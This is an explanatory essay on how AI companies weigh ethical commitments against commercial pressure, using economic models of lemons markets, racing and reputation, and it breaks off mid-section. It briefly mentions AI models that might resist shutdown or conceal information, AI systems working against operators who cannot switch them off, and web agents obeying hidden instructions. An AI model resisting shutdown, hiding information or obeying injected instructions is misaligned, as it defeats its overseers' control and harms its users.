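# Ethical commitments and commercial pressure in AI product development

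## What AI companies promise and what their customers buy

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies sell chatbots to the public, agents that write software, and models that other firms build into their own services. Most of the large ones also promise to develop AI responsibly. An ethical commitment is an AI company's promise, public or internal, to limit harm even when doing so costs money or slows development. Commercial pressure is the influence of customers, competitors and investors on the company's decisions. A safeguard is a measure that reduces harm from a product, such as a filter, a refusal rule or a test before release. Ethical commitments and commercial pressure conflict whenever a safeguard would delay the product, raise its price or make it less useful.

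### Kinds of commitment

Published principles are the loosest kind of commitment AI companies make. Google issued a list in 2018, and most large developers now have something similar, with headings such as fairness, privacy and benefit to society. Staff can learn from such a list what to care about, but seldom how much to give up for it, so it is hard for an outsider to show that a company has broken its word.

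Many companies also employ people for responsible AI work, which covers fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and accountability. Such a team might measure whether a face-recognition system fails more often on people with dark skin, or review a product before launch. The team's influence depends largely on whether it can delay a launch or only advise against one.

Safety frameworks are more specific. In them, frontier companies, which develop the most capable general models, publish rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before further development or release. The rules are usually conditional. For example, if a model is found to give real help to someone building a biological weapon, certain protections must be in place before anyone outside the company can use it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have safety frameworks, which they write themselves and can change.

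Limits on use restrict what customers may do with a product or who may have it. The investment research firm Sacra's *Anthropic* describes a model that Anthropic sold in two forms with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 was on general sale, while only members of trusted programmes in cybersecurity and the life sciences could use Mythos 5.1. Such limits put revenue at risk. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that between 5% and 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its policies or terms of service. That is roughly $1.7 to $2.3 billion of the $33.2 billion that Sacra gives for the period. Some outside experts think much of it comes from distillation, in which someone queries a model an immense number of times and trains another model on the answers. Banning distillation protects Anthropic's business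 at least as much as it protects the public, so not all of this revenue should be counted as money at stake for ethics.

A company can also write a commitment into its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, describes the company as a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Its directors must balance the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake, generally elects a majority of the board. In 2025, OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit foundation. A duty to balance profit against other aims gives directors legal room to accept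 a lower profit, but it does not specify how much lower.

### Whom the promises protect

AI products can harm their users, as when a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a medicine or leaks a private conversation. They can also harm people who are neither buyer nor seller, which is called external harm. For example, a scammer calls a pensioner in her grandson's cloned voice, or a classmate turns a girl's photograph into a fake nude. Harm on a very large scale would affect both groups. The standard examples are a biological weapon, an attack on a power grid, and an AI system that works against its operators and that they cannot switch off. According to Sacra's summary, Anthropic warns investors that its models might resist shutdown or conceal information, and that catastrophic liabilities could exceed its insurance.

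In business sales, the buyer and the user are often different people. When an employer buys a tool that ranks job applicants, a recruiter uses it, and an applicant it ranks unfairly suffers the harm without having chosen the product.

The commitments cover these harms unevenly. Principles and responsible AI teams mostly concern users and identifiable third parties, while safety frameworks deal almost entirely with catastrophe. A company can therefore follow its framework fully and still release a product that is very useful to scammers.

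### Who buys, and how they pay

Most consumers pay nothing. OpenAI's ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, of whom 100 million, or one in twelve, paid for a subscription, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI筹备IPO* (2026), a Chinese report that relays Bloomberg. Subscribers usually pay monthly. Anthropic charges $20 a month for its basic individual plan and $100 or $200 for heavier use. Advertisers pay for some of the users who don't subscribe. 财新网's *ChatGPT广告业务上线不足200天 年化经常性收入达10亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Caixin, put OpenAI's advertising revenue at a yearly rate of $1 billion less than 200 days after launch. The ads tend to appear after ChatGPT's answers, and advertisers mostly pay by the click or by results. Anthropic sells no advertising, as Rijo (2026) noted in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, and it bought a Super Bowl campaign promising to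 keep its chatbot Claude ad-free.

Software developers pay by the token, a fragment of text a little shorter than an average English word. In late 2026, according to Sacra, Anthropic charged $2 per million input tokens for its Sonnet 5.5 model, $4 for Opus 5.5 and $10 for Fable 5.1, and five times as much for output tokens on each. An agent that reads two million tokens of code and writes 200,000 would therefore cost $6 on Sonnet, $12 on Opus or $30 on Fable. A developer who runs thousands of such jobs a day will notice the difference, and will notice just as quickly if a safety check adds a tenth to the bill.

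Businesses often pay both a fee for each employee's seat and a charge for what the employees use. Fried counted nearly 2,000 customers who pay Anthropic at least $1 million a year, and the five largest brought in about a quarter of its revenue. Many of these customers make no commitment beyond the current year. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which invest in the company, supply its computing and compete with it. Governments buy many of the same products, usually under negotiated contracts, and the limits on use can be part of the negotiation.

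The payment model determines what increases a seller's revenue. A flat subscription charges light and heavy users the same amount, although heavy users cost more to serve. Revenue from usage-based pricing grows with how much customers use the product, and advertising revenue grows with the number of people who view and click on ads.

Businesses now provide most of the revenue at both leading specialist AI companies. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November 2026 that business customers bring in more than half of its revenue (吕, 2026, *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备*, in the Chinese financial outlet Yicai). At Anthropic, usage-based charges made up 79% of revenue in the first nine months of the year, and subscriptions made up 21%. EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* attributed about 80% of Anthropic's business to enterprise clients.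 It forecast that only 5.4% of American internet users would use Claude in a given week of 2026, compared with 30% for ChatGPT and 21.8% for Google's Gemini.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue figures are not directly comparable because the companies count some sales through partners differently. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion for Anthropic, and The Information reported $10 billion for OpenAI in *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. When a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the whole $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense, whereas OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, attributed a $20 billion difference between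 two published figures for OpenAI's annualized revenue to this accounting choice.

For Google, Microsoft and Meta, by contrast, AI is one product among many. Google can put Gemini into its search engine, office software and phones, and also sells it to businesses through its cloud service. Microsoft adds AI to office software that companies already subscribe to. Meta offers a free assistant inside its social networks, which make their money from advertising. An AI product from these companies does not need to earn much directly if it keeps people using another product that does.

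### Price, quality and the cost of safety

Price is what the customer pays per month, seat or token, or per click for an advertiser. Quality is how well the product does what the buyer wants, including its accuracy, speed, range and reliability. The cost of safety is what the company or the customer loses to a safeguard in money, speed, usefulness or time.

Some of what is called "safety" is simply product quality. If a coding agent deletes a customer's database, the customer is harmed, finds out within minutes, and may well switch to a competitor. Work that makes this less likely is safety work, and it is also what the customer is paying for. By contrast, a voice generator that refuses to imitate people without their consent protects strangers, most of whom will never learn that the rule exists, while the buyer gets a product that does slightly less than it could. That refusal is harder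 to advertise than a coding agent's low error rate, except to buyers who care about strangers or fear a lawsuit.

Many safeguards protect both the buyer and other people. AI agents that browse the web can obey instructions hidden in a page, and a defence against this keeps them from leaking the buyer's files or sending fraudulent mail to others. A shop doesn't want the chatbot on its website to insult visitors, because that would embarrass the shop. Safeguards against catastrophic risks also protect each buyer, but only as one of several billion people. When a company reports that its customers demand safety, those customers may therefore mean protection for themselves, for others, or for both.

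### One launch decision

A hypothetical company sells an assistant that reads a customer's email and calendar. Its engineers have just finished a feature that lets the assistant phone people in a natural voice, to move a dentist's appointment or chase an unpaid invoice. Testers find that the assistant books the wrong date in about one call in thirty. It also too often complies when a tester tells it to pose as a bank's fraud department and ask for an account number. The engineers can fix the date errors in a week, but the impersonation problem needs another month of training and tests.

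The trial customers have complained loudly about the dates. None has mentioned impersonation, because none has tried it. One large customer wants the feature before the quarter ends, and because it pays per call, it could realistically move to another provider. According to Sacra, companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work between them as new releases change which model does a task best.

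Meanwhile, a rival has announced that it will release the same feature in three weeks. A competent fraudster could also remove the refusals from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The product manager therefore argues that a month's delay would protect nobody. He is probably half right, but how much a delay would protect people depends on how many fraudsters would take that trouble. Real companies reason in a similar way about much larger risks. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, lists keeping customers from moving to cheaper open-weight providers as one of the reasons frontier companies have to outpace one another. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic as willing to slow the development of its most advanced models only if the whole industry does.

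The finance director, meanwhile, has given investors a quarterly forecast that includes the new feature. OpenAI is a current example of this pressure. In early December 2026, ahead of a planned stock market listing, Brockman told staff that the company's chief measure would be "time-discounted revenue", meaning expected future revenue converted into its value today, and that they should weigh a project's effect on revenue before pursuing it. According to 凤凰网, he added that most projects should aim at a horizon of about six months. Staff should accept the pressures that come with a disciplined business, he wrote, but "resist those which get in the way of the mission" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears*). Somebody has to decide case by case which pressures those are.

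The invented company has commitments too, but they settle little. Its principles include preventing deception but don't specify how long a launch should wait for that. The head of responsible AI can object but has no veto. Its safety framework covers catastrophes, so it doesn't apply to telephone fraud. Its usage policy forbids impersonation, so the company can close a fraudster's account, but most likely only after somebody has lost money. If the company is a public benefit corporation, its directors may choose to delay the launch but don't have to.

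Instead of launching now or waiting until next month, the company could correct the dates and launch in a week, with calls limited to businesses' listed numbers and the assistant announcing at the start of each call that it is an AI. These safeguards would make the product less useful to customers.

Views differ on whether such decisions, repeated across an industry, push safety and ethics aside, or whether market incentives can be reconciled with ethical development. One view is that markets work against ethics, because a company that pays for protections its customers do not value will lose business to competitors that skip them. Another is that safety helps companies sell their products, because customers avoid products and companies they cannot trust. A third is that the outcome depends on whether laws and shared rules make a careful company's rivals bear the same costs.

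## The case that markets work against ethics

Commercial pressure could work against ethics even if well-meaning people run AI companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has a conscience and means what he writes about the dangers of AI. Karpf still expects the worst from a few lightly regulated companies competing for market share and investors' money, because he thinks good intentions warp easily and predictably. Amodei partly agrees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he warned of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives", although he also hopes to get companies to compete on safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, told Mills that people inside the leading companies keep discussing whether they should stop.

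Economic theory offers several explanations of how a company full of such people could end up careless.

### Buyers cannot see safety

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) offers one explanation, using the example of used cars. An owner knows whether his car is a "lemon" (a bad car), but a buyer doesn't. Good and bad cars therefore sell at the same price, which reflects the average quality of the cars on sale. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars, which lowers the average quality.

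In Akerlof's numerical example, car quality is evenly distributed from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at 1.5 times its quality, so selling any car could benefit both sides. But at a price of 1, owners offer only cars of quality 1 or less. These have an average quality of 0.5, so buyers will pay only 0.75. At any other price, buyers will likewise pay less than owners ask, so no cars are sold.

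Safety in an AI product is at least as hard to inspect. A buyer can learn in an afternoon how well a chatbot writes, but not whether it will leak their conversations next year.

Suppose an assistant costs $10 a month to supply without a safeguard and $12 with it. The safeguard protects the buyer, who would value the safe version at $15 and the unsafe one at $11. The safe version is the better product because it is worth $3 more than it costs to supply, while the unsafe one is worth only $1 more.

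Now suppose buyers can't tell the two apart. If a share *s* of the assistants on sale is safe, the average assistant is worth 15*s* + 11(1 − *s*), or 11 + 4*s*, and buyers will pay no more than that. When half are safe, the price is $13, so a careful company earns $1 per customer and a careless one earns $3. Some companies drop the safeguard for the extra $2, which lowers *s* and the price every company can charge. Once *s* falls below one quarter, the price is below $12 and careful companies lose money on every customer, so they leave the market or give up the safeguard. The price ends at $11, and buyers get the unsafe version even though they would have paid more for the safe one.

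A company that wants only profit will drop the safeguard even when all its rivals keep theirs, because doing so saves $2 and barely changes the price. A company with principles can accept lower profits than its rivals, but it can't sell at a loss indefinitely. Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes the legitimate business it drives out, as well as the money that cheated buyers lose.

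The example assumes that buyers never find out what they bought, that careful companies can't prove they are careful, and that sellers can charge the full amount buyers are willing to pay. If competition pushes the price lower, careful companies leave the market even sooner.

The other two assumptions are more open to attack. Akerlof himself listed guarantees, licensing and brand names among the institutions that counteract the problem. A brand lets customers retaliate by no longer buying it. Suppose a company that customers trust to be safe charges $15 a month and earns $3 of that as profit from each customer. If it secretly drops the safeguard, it earns $5 a month until customers notice, then $1 a month because they will pay only $11. If they notice after one month, the company has gained $2 once and loses $2 in every later month. If they notice after three years, cheating may well be profitable.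 The threat of losing repeat purchases therefore helps deter failures that customers discover at once, such as a deleted database, but does little to deter rare or slow harms that they may never trace back to the product.

Careful companies can also try to prove that their products are safe. Athenarium's *Cars and lemons* quotes the economist David Autor, who describes full disclosure as the inverse of the lemons problem, with good products driving down the price of bad ones. The outcome depends on whether sellers can credibly disclose quality and on what disclosure costs them.

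Even an imperfect test can help. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) modelled a market in which every good AI system has a high accuracy score, but so does one bad system in three. If a public safety test had the same error rate, and a quarter of the assistants in the example were safe, half of those that passed would be safe, and buyers would pay $13 for one of them. Careful companies could then survive until the safe share fell to one tenth, instead of one quarter. This depends on careless companies not learning to pass the test, and Erlei and colleagues note that sellers generally have reasons to publish flattering results and hide the rest. Still, better information would in principle solve the lemons problem, because the problem arises from buyers' lack of information.

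### Harm that falls on strangers

Informing buyers doesn't help when the harm falls on other people. If prices stay the same but the safeguard's $4 benefit goes to strangers, perhaps by stopping a voice generator from imitating people without their consent, buyers who know which version is safe will still pay only $11 for it, because it does nothing more for them than the unsafe one. A company that includes the safeguard loses $1 on each sale, while a rival that omits it earns $1. Nobody supplies the safe version for profit, although spending $2 would spare strangers $4 of harm. The strangers would gladly pay the $2, but until a fraudster calls, they don't know that they are the ones who would be harmed.

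Some buyers want the harmful version of a product. *The Morality of Markets* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2023) gives the example of dictators buying weapons. A fraudster shopping for a voice generator is a similar customer, and a company that doesn't let its product imitate real people loses him to a competitor.

This argument assumes that buyers get nothing from the safeguard, don't care about strangers, and face no law that makes them or the company pay for the harm. But many safeguards protect the buyer too. Since this one costs $2, informed buyers would pay for it if at least $2 of the $4 benefit came to them. The defence against hidden instructions on web pages may well benefit them that much. Companies in a market like this supply safeguards according to how much they protect customers, and any protection for strangers is incidental.

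Buyers may also care about harm to others. Someone who minds a dollar of harm to a stranger as much as 50 cents of harm to himself would pay the extra $2. How many customers behave this way is an empirical question, but a careful company can differentiate its product and sell to the minority who do.

Product differentiation can keep a careful company in business, but how much it helps people other than the customer depends on who does the harm. If an employer switches to a fairer tool for screening job applicants, its own applicants benefit, even if no other employer follows. But a voice generator that only conscientious people buy protects hardly anyone from phone fraud, because the fraudsters use a different one.

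### Owners who would pay for ethics themselves

An owner who cares about strangers could also pay for the safeguard out of profits. Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, explained why competition may stop her. He treated ethical conduct as a normal good, something people buy more of as they get richer. Suppose one shoe factory hires children because they are cheaper than adults, and lowers its prices. Its competitors have to lower theirs too, so their owners earn less. This makes them less willing to pay for ethical conduct, and some start hiring children as well. Shleifer argued that competition can spread this practice, which critics blame on greed, even among owners who dislike it.

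His example of manipulated earnings is closer to the situation of AI companies. During the technology bubble around 2000, companies that reported inflated earnings could raise money more cheaply and buy other companies with their overvalued shares. A company with honest accounts risked a takeover. Frontier AI companies also compete for capital. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that spending on scaling AI will exceed $7 trillion over five years, and the companies will have to earn a profit on it. If a careful company looks slow to investors, it will probably raise money on worse terms and have less to spend on care.

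Shleifer doubted that consumers would solve the problem, since in the short run people want cheaper shoes and mostly don't care who makes them. He had somewhat more hope for moral persuasion, at least with companies that earned "rents", meaning profits above what they need to survive. Protesters could persuade Nike, which earned rents from its brand, more easily than they could persuade an anonymous subcontractor.

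He was still optimistic about the long run. He argued that competition makes societies richer, and that richer societies pay more for ethical conduct, through both private choices and government.

His optimism is more reassuring about child labour than about an AI catastrophe. A country can ban child labour once it is rich enough, but an AI catastrophe might happen before then and be irreversible.

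Dewatripont and Tirole challenge the argument by showing that, under certain conditions, the intensity of competition makes no difference to how ethically companies behave. Suppose that a safeguard costs $1 per sale to supply and makes the product $1 less attractive to buyers. The company can keep every customer by cutting its price by $1, so the safeguard costs it $2 per sale, however many rivals it has. The owner will add the safeguard only if they value the harm avoided at more than $2 per sale. When competition is fiercer, a company that adds a safeguard without cutting its price loses more customers, but it would have earned less from each of them. With flexible prices and constant costs per sale, the two effects cancel out.

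The disagreement arises largely because Shleifer assumes that owners care less about ethics as their incomes fall, whereas Dewatripont and Tirole assume that owners give ethics a fixed weight against profit. Dewatripont and Tirole's result also offers strangers only limited reassurance, because an owner who gives ethics little weight will neglect it even with a monopoly.

The result fails when prices can't adjust. A regulator or an app store may fix them, and a company with a free chatbot can't lower its price to make up for the chatbot's refusals. The result also fails when a careful company can't break even. In the voice generator example, the safe version costs the company $12 and sells for $11, a loss no owner can sustain for long without other income. Dewatripont and Tirole find that very ethical suppliers in this position end up copying less ethical ones, unless something shelters them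 from competition. Competition therefore threatens ethics most where margins are thin. A company with a popular product and healthy profits should be able to afford more care, unless it fears losing its lead.

### Racing to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that fear. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first transformative AI, and every team would rather its own AI succeed than cause a disaster. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of precautions, again written *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

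A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. For a company, *e* could represent the commercial loss from coming second. A high *µ* means that skill matters a lot compared with cutting corners.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own precautions. Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team reduces its precautions by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *es*, so the expected gain is *εes*/*µ*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely, for an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. The gain equals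 the loss when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If *µ* is at least *en*, teams take full precautions.

When each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), capped at 1, so the weakest teams take the most risk. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team wins and chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e*, also capped at 1, where *Δ* is its lead over the runner-up. At that level, the runner-up would gain too little from overtaking to justify the added risk.

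With *µ* set at 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More competitors, more hostility and more information all raise the risk here. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a clear reason to cut corners. One exception is when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal. Adding teams then lowers the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that cut corners.

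The model also gives some grounds for optimism, because a leader with a lead of at least *e* has time to spare and takes full precautions. If coming second is less bad, a smaller lead is enough. Leads in the AI business may often be too short for this, given that customers often shift work between OpenAI and Anthropic. But the model has a single winner and a single choice of precautions, while real companies share a market and release products repeatedly, so it fits a race to a decisive breakthrough much better than the launch of a telephone assistant.

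*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a similar trap without a decisive winner, in which all companies can end up investing less in safety than they would like while their relative positions stay about the same. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental support for the idea that competitors influence one another in this way. It reports that people playing a race game chose unsafe development more often when they were behind. A game is weak evidence about companies with boards and lawyers, but it suggests that caution depends on position in the race as well as character.

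Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to separate two motives for racing. Each company wants the commercial prize, and each bears only part of the danger its own speed creates. In his main scenario, three competing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule that served the companies' joint interests would stretch this to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. If the contest for the prize is removed before the other motive, more than 90% of that gap closes. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%.

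Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organisation, and then set the strength of the contest so that companies would choose the assumed speed. These figures therefore don't measure how fast real companies race. He adds an estimate of how much of such a race would have to come from the desire to win.

In Gan's model, a company that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only partly. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that agreeing to slow down together may be illegal, since antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Even so, a race doesn't excuse everything a company does. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* criticises Amodei for treating the commercial race as an external force of nature, and Karpf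 observes that Amodei's worries haven't led him to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

Even companies that care only about profit may choose not to race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When this risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and a leader may pause until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, so much depends on what each firm expects of the other.

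Patience also makes restraint more likely in their model. Brockman's instruction that most OpenAI projects should aim for a horizon of about six months is therefore discouraging if the company weighs risks over the same period as revenue.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that abandons it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, by contrast, teams choose their precautions once, so knowing that a rival is close can only tempt them to cut corners. When firms can keep watching and reacting, openness lets each check that the other is still holding back.

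The firms that Fudenberg and Koh describe hold back because they fear for their own profits. That fear could also restrain companies when a catastrophe might ruin the whole industry, if they believe in the danger. But it gives them no reason to delay a product that helps fraudsters rob pensioners, since that harm leaves both firms in business.

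## The case that safety and ethics sell

A safeguard can earn back more than it costs if it wins customers or keeps good engineers from leaving, so even a company that cared only about money would add it. Anthropic's founders built a business on this idea. Jack Clark, its co-founder and policy chief, described the bet to Perrigo in *Inside Anthropic*: "we will show in business that a safer technology makes more money". Anthropic's leaders are the best-known defenders of this view, but they also sell the product, so their statements are better treated as arguments than as evidence.

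### Customers, staff and permission to operate

The businesses that provide most of Anthropic's revenue want models that behave predictably. A bank that gives its customers a chatbot risks invented answers and leaked account details. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told a Stanford audience that "It's actually really good for business to be safe," in an interview published by McDowell (2026). In WIRED's *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*, she compared Anthropic's reports on its models' failures to a carmaker's crash tests. A buyer alarmed by film of a dummy flying through a windscreen may be more willing to buy the car after learning that the maker then improved it. She also argued that companies that have built their daily work around a model with few harmful errors have no reason to switch to one that scores worse. A careful seller would then set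 a minimum standard for the whole market.

Some safeguards that businesses want also protect the public. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, describes separate AI models that screen users' requests to Claude and its answers. Such filters can keep a shop's chatbot from producing hate speech, and also make it harder to obtain instructions for a biological weapon.

Employees matter too, partly because they can see neglect that customers can't. Dario Amodei and six senior colleagues resigned from OpenAI in late 2020, in part over safety, because they thought the company was putting too much emphasis on commercial products. Seven more OpenAI employees soon joined them at Anthropic, which they built into one of OpenAI's strongest competitors. By the summer of 2025, according to Kahn, Anthropic was earning slightly more than OpenAI from businesses that build AI models into their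 own software ($3.1 billion against $2.9 billion).

Amodei has also said that many of his staff turned down very large offers from Meta in 2025 because they believed in Anthropic's mission. But in the same interview, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he said that the company's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, so staff who owned shares also had a financial reason to stay.

Permission to operate is the tolerance of governments and the public. A company with a record of care may get the benefit of the doubt after an accident, and it will have less to change when new rules arrive. According to Kahn, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of exaggerating threats to win support for rules that it was best placed to follow. Dario Amodei denies that most of what Anthropic advocates would help large companies. If Sacks were right, care would also give Anthropic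 an advantage over its competitors under the rules it supported.

### Reputation as an incentive

None of these benefits requires a company to be sincere. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, assumed that managers value only wealth, not honesty, and that no court enforces their promises. In their model, buyers can't judge quality before they buy, but if a company sells one customer a worse product than it promised, every other customer finds out by the next period and stops buying from it.

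Even this severe punishment doesn't always deter cheating. If competition has pushed the price down to the cost of making a good product, an honest company earns nothing above its costs, so it has no future profits to lose. It can sell a bad product at the price of a good one, take the profit and leave. Buyers who expect this will pay only the price of a bad product. Klein and Leffler showed that the price must include a premium large enough for the profits from future sales to outweigh the gain from cheating once. They credit the idea to Adam Smith, who noticed that goldsmiths earned more than equally skilled workers because customers had to trust them with precious metals.

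In their model, discovery is certain. Many harms from AI are rare or hard to trace, so it helps to add a yearly chance *q* that customers discover the neglect and the business ends. Let *p* be the price, *c_h* the cost of supplying the product with the safeguard, *c_l* the cost without it, and *r* the yearly interest rate.

A company that drops the safeguard for one year saves *c_h* − *c_l*. With probability *q*, it loses a profit of *p* − *c_h* in every later year, and that stream of profits is worth (*p* − *c_h*)/*r* today. Care therefore pays when

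*q*(*p* − *c_h*) ≥ *r*(*c_h* − *c_l*).

The assistant in the earlier example cost $12 a month to supply with the safeguard and $10 without it. If it sells for $13, the company has a margin of $1 and could save $2 by cheating. At an interest rate of 10%, care pays only if the chance of discovery is at least 20% a year. (Using yearly amounts would multiply both sides by twelve and change nothing.)

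The required chance depends heavily on the other numbers. If discovery drives away only some customers, the left side of the condition shrinks in proportion. In every row below, dropping the safeguard saves $2.

| Margin with the safeguard | Interest rate | Customers lost on discovery | Yearly chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | 10% | All | 7% |
| $1.00 | 10% | All | 20% |
| $1.00 | 10% | Half | 40% |
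| $1.00 | 30% | All | 60% |
| $0.20 | 10% | All | 100% |

Reputation is therefore the strongest incentive for a profitable, patient company whose failures soon become public. A company that badly needs money this quarter gives less weight to future profits, as if its interest rate were high. Price competition also weakens the incentive, because it removes the profit margin the company would fear losing.

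Klein and Leffler note that the premium has to be higher when customers forget past cheating, or when new customers keep arriving who haven't heard about it. A company's size helps, since a cheated customer's friends are more likely to use the same company if it is large. Spending that the company can't recover also helps, such as advertising for a brand that would be worthless after a scandal. Customers can treat such spending as a sign that the company expects to stay honest.

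Customers must also know whose product they are using. Someone who gets a bad answer from a shop's chatbot may have no idea which company made the underlying model. If they blame AI in general, the reputations of careful companies suffer along with that of the careless one.

### Pulling rivals up

Dario Amodei hopes that a careful company can improve its competitors too. Lichtenberg (2025) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* that Amodei warns of a "race to the bottom" and calls for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to build safer systems. Amodei told Perrigo that he wanted to "pull the ecosystem in a direction where everyone can be the good guy".

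He compares the present situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners gains by betraying the other, although both would do better if both stayed silent. AI companies likewise gain by taking risks that leave everyone worse off. "I want to change the ecosystem so there is no prisoner's dilemma," he said. To do that, a company has to adopt a safeguard and still sell well. Its rivals' customers and staff can then ask why those rivals don't have it, and once the rivals copy it, the first company is no longer at a disadvantage for having it.

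Customers who reward precautions could reduce the risk of disaster in an AI race, as a small change to the 2013 racing model of Armstrong and colleagues shows. In the original model, a team's score is its capability minus its precautions, *c* − *s*. Suppose customers' rewards add *vs* to the score, making it *c* − (1 − *v*)*s*. If *v* is above 1, precautions help a team win, and every team takes full precautions. A weaker reward also helps. With five teams, maximum enmity and no capabilities known, the original model gave a 60% probability of disaster. If *v* is 0.5, precautions slow a team down half as much, teams take twice as many, and the probability falls to 20%. This assumes that customers can see how careful each team is.

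The main evidence for a race to the top is the spread of safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Amodei said at an event in early 2025 that "the other companies all followed suit" within a few months (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, transcript). That sequence doesn't establish that Anthropic caused the others to act. Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that companies under the same regulatory pressure might have adopted similar frameworks without Anthropic's example.

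Companies can also copy a document more easily than they can follow it. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank, told Perrigo that the companies' voluntary process "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive". Competition can spread a careful company's commitments to its rivals, but it can evidently weaken them too. In February 2026, Anthropic removed the commitment in its policy that could have stopped a release, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*).

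An earlier episode is also discouraging. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had a chatbot ready but held it back for more safety tests, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. Perrigo estimates that the delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, although it did improve the company's standing with people who worry about AI safety.

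Amodei hoped that voluntary policies would lead to binding ones, and he never offered the race to the top as a substitute for law. In June 2026, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that other companies had come to agree with Anthropic's positions, but he also wanted the government to have the power to block dangerous models.

### What business buyers choose

If safety sells, it should matter to businesses choosing a model. Much of the evidence on how they choose comes from people with a financial interest in the answer. Salesforce, a software company, has invested in Anthropic. One of its managers told Kahn that customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed Salesforce towards Anthropic because they considered Claude more secure. Kahn adds, however, that safety tests by independent organisations support those customers' impression.

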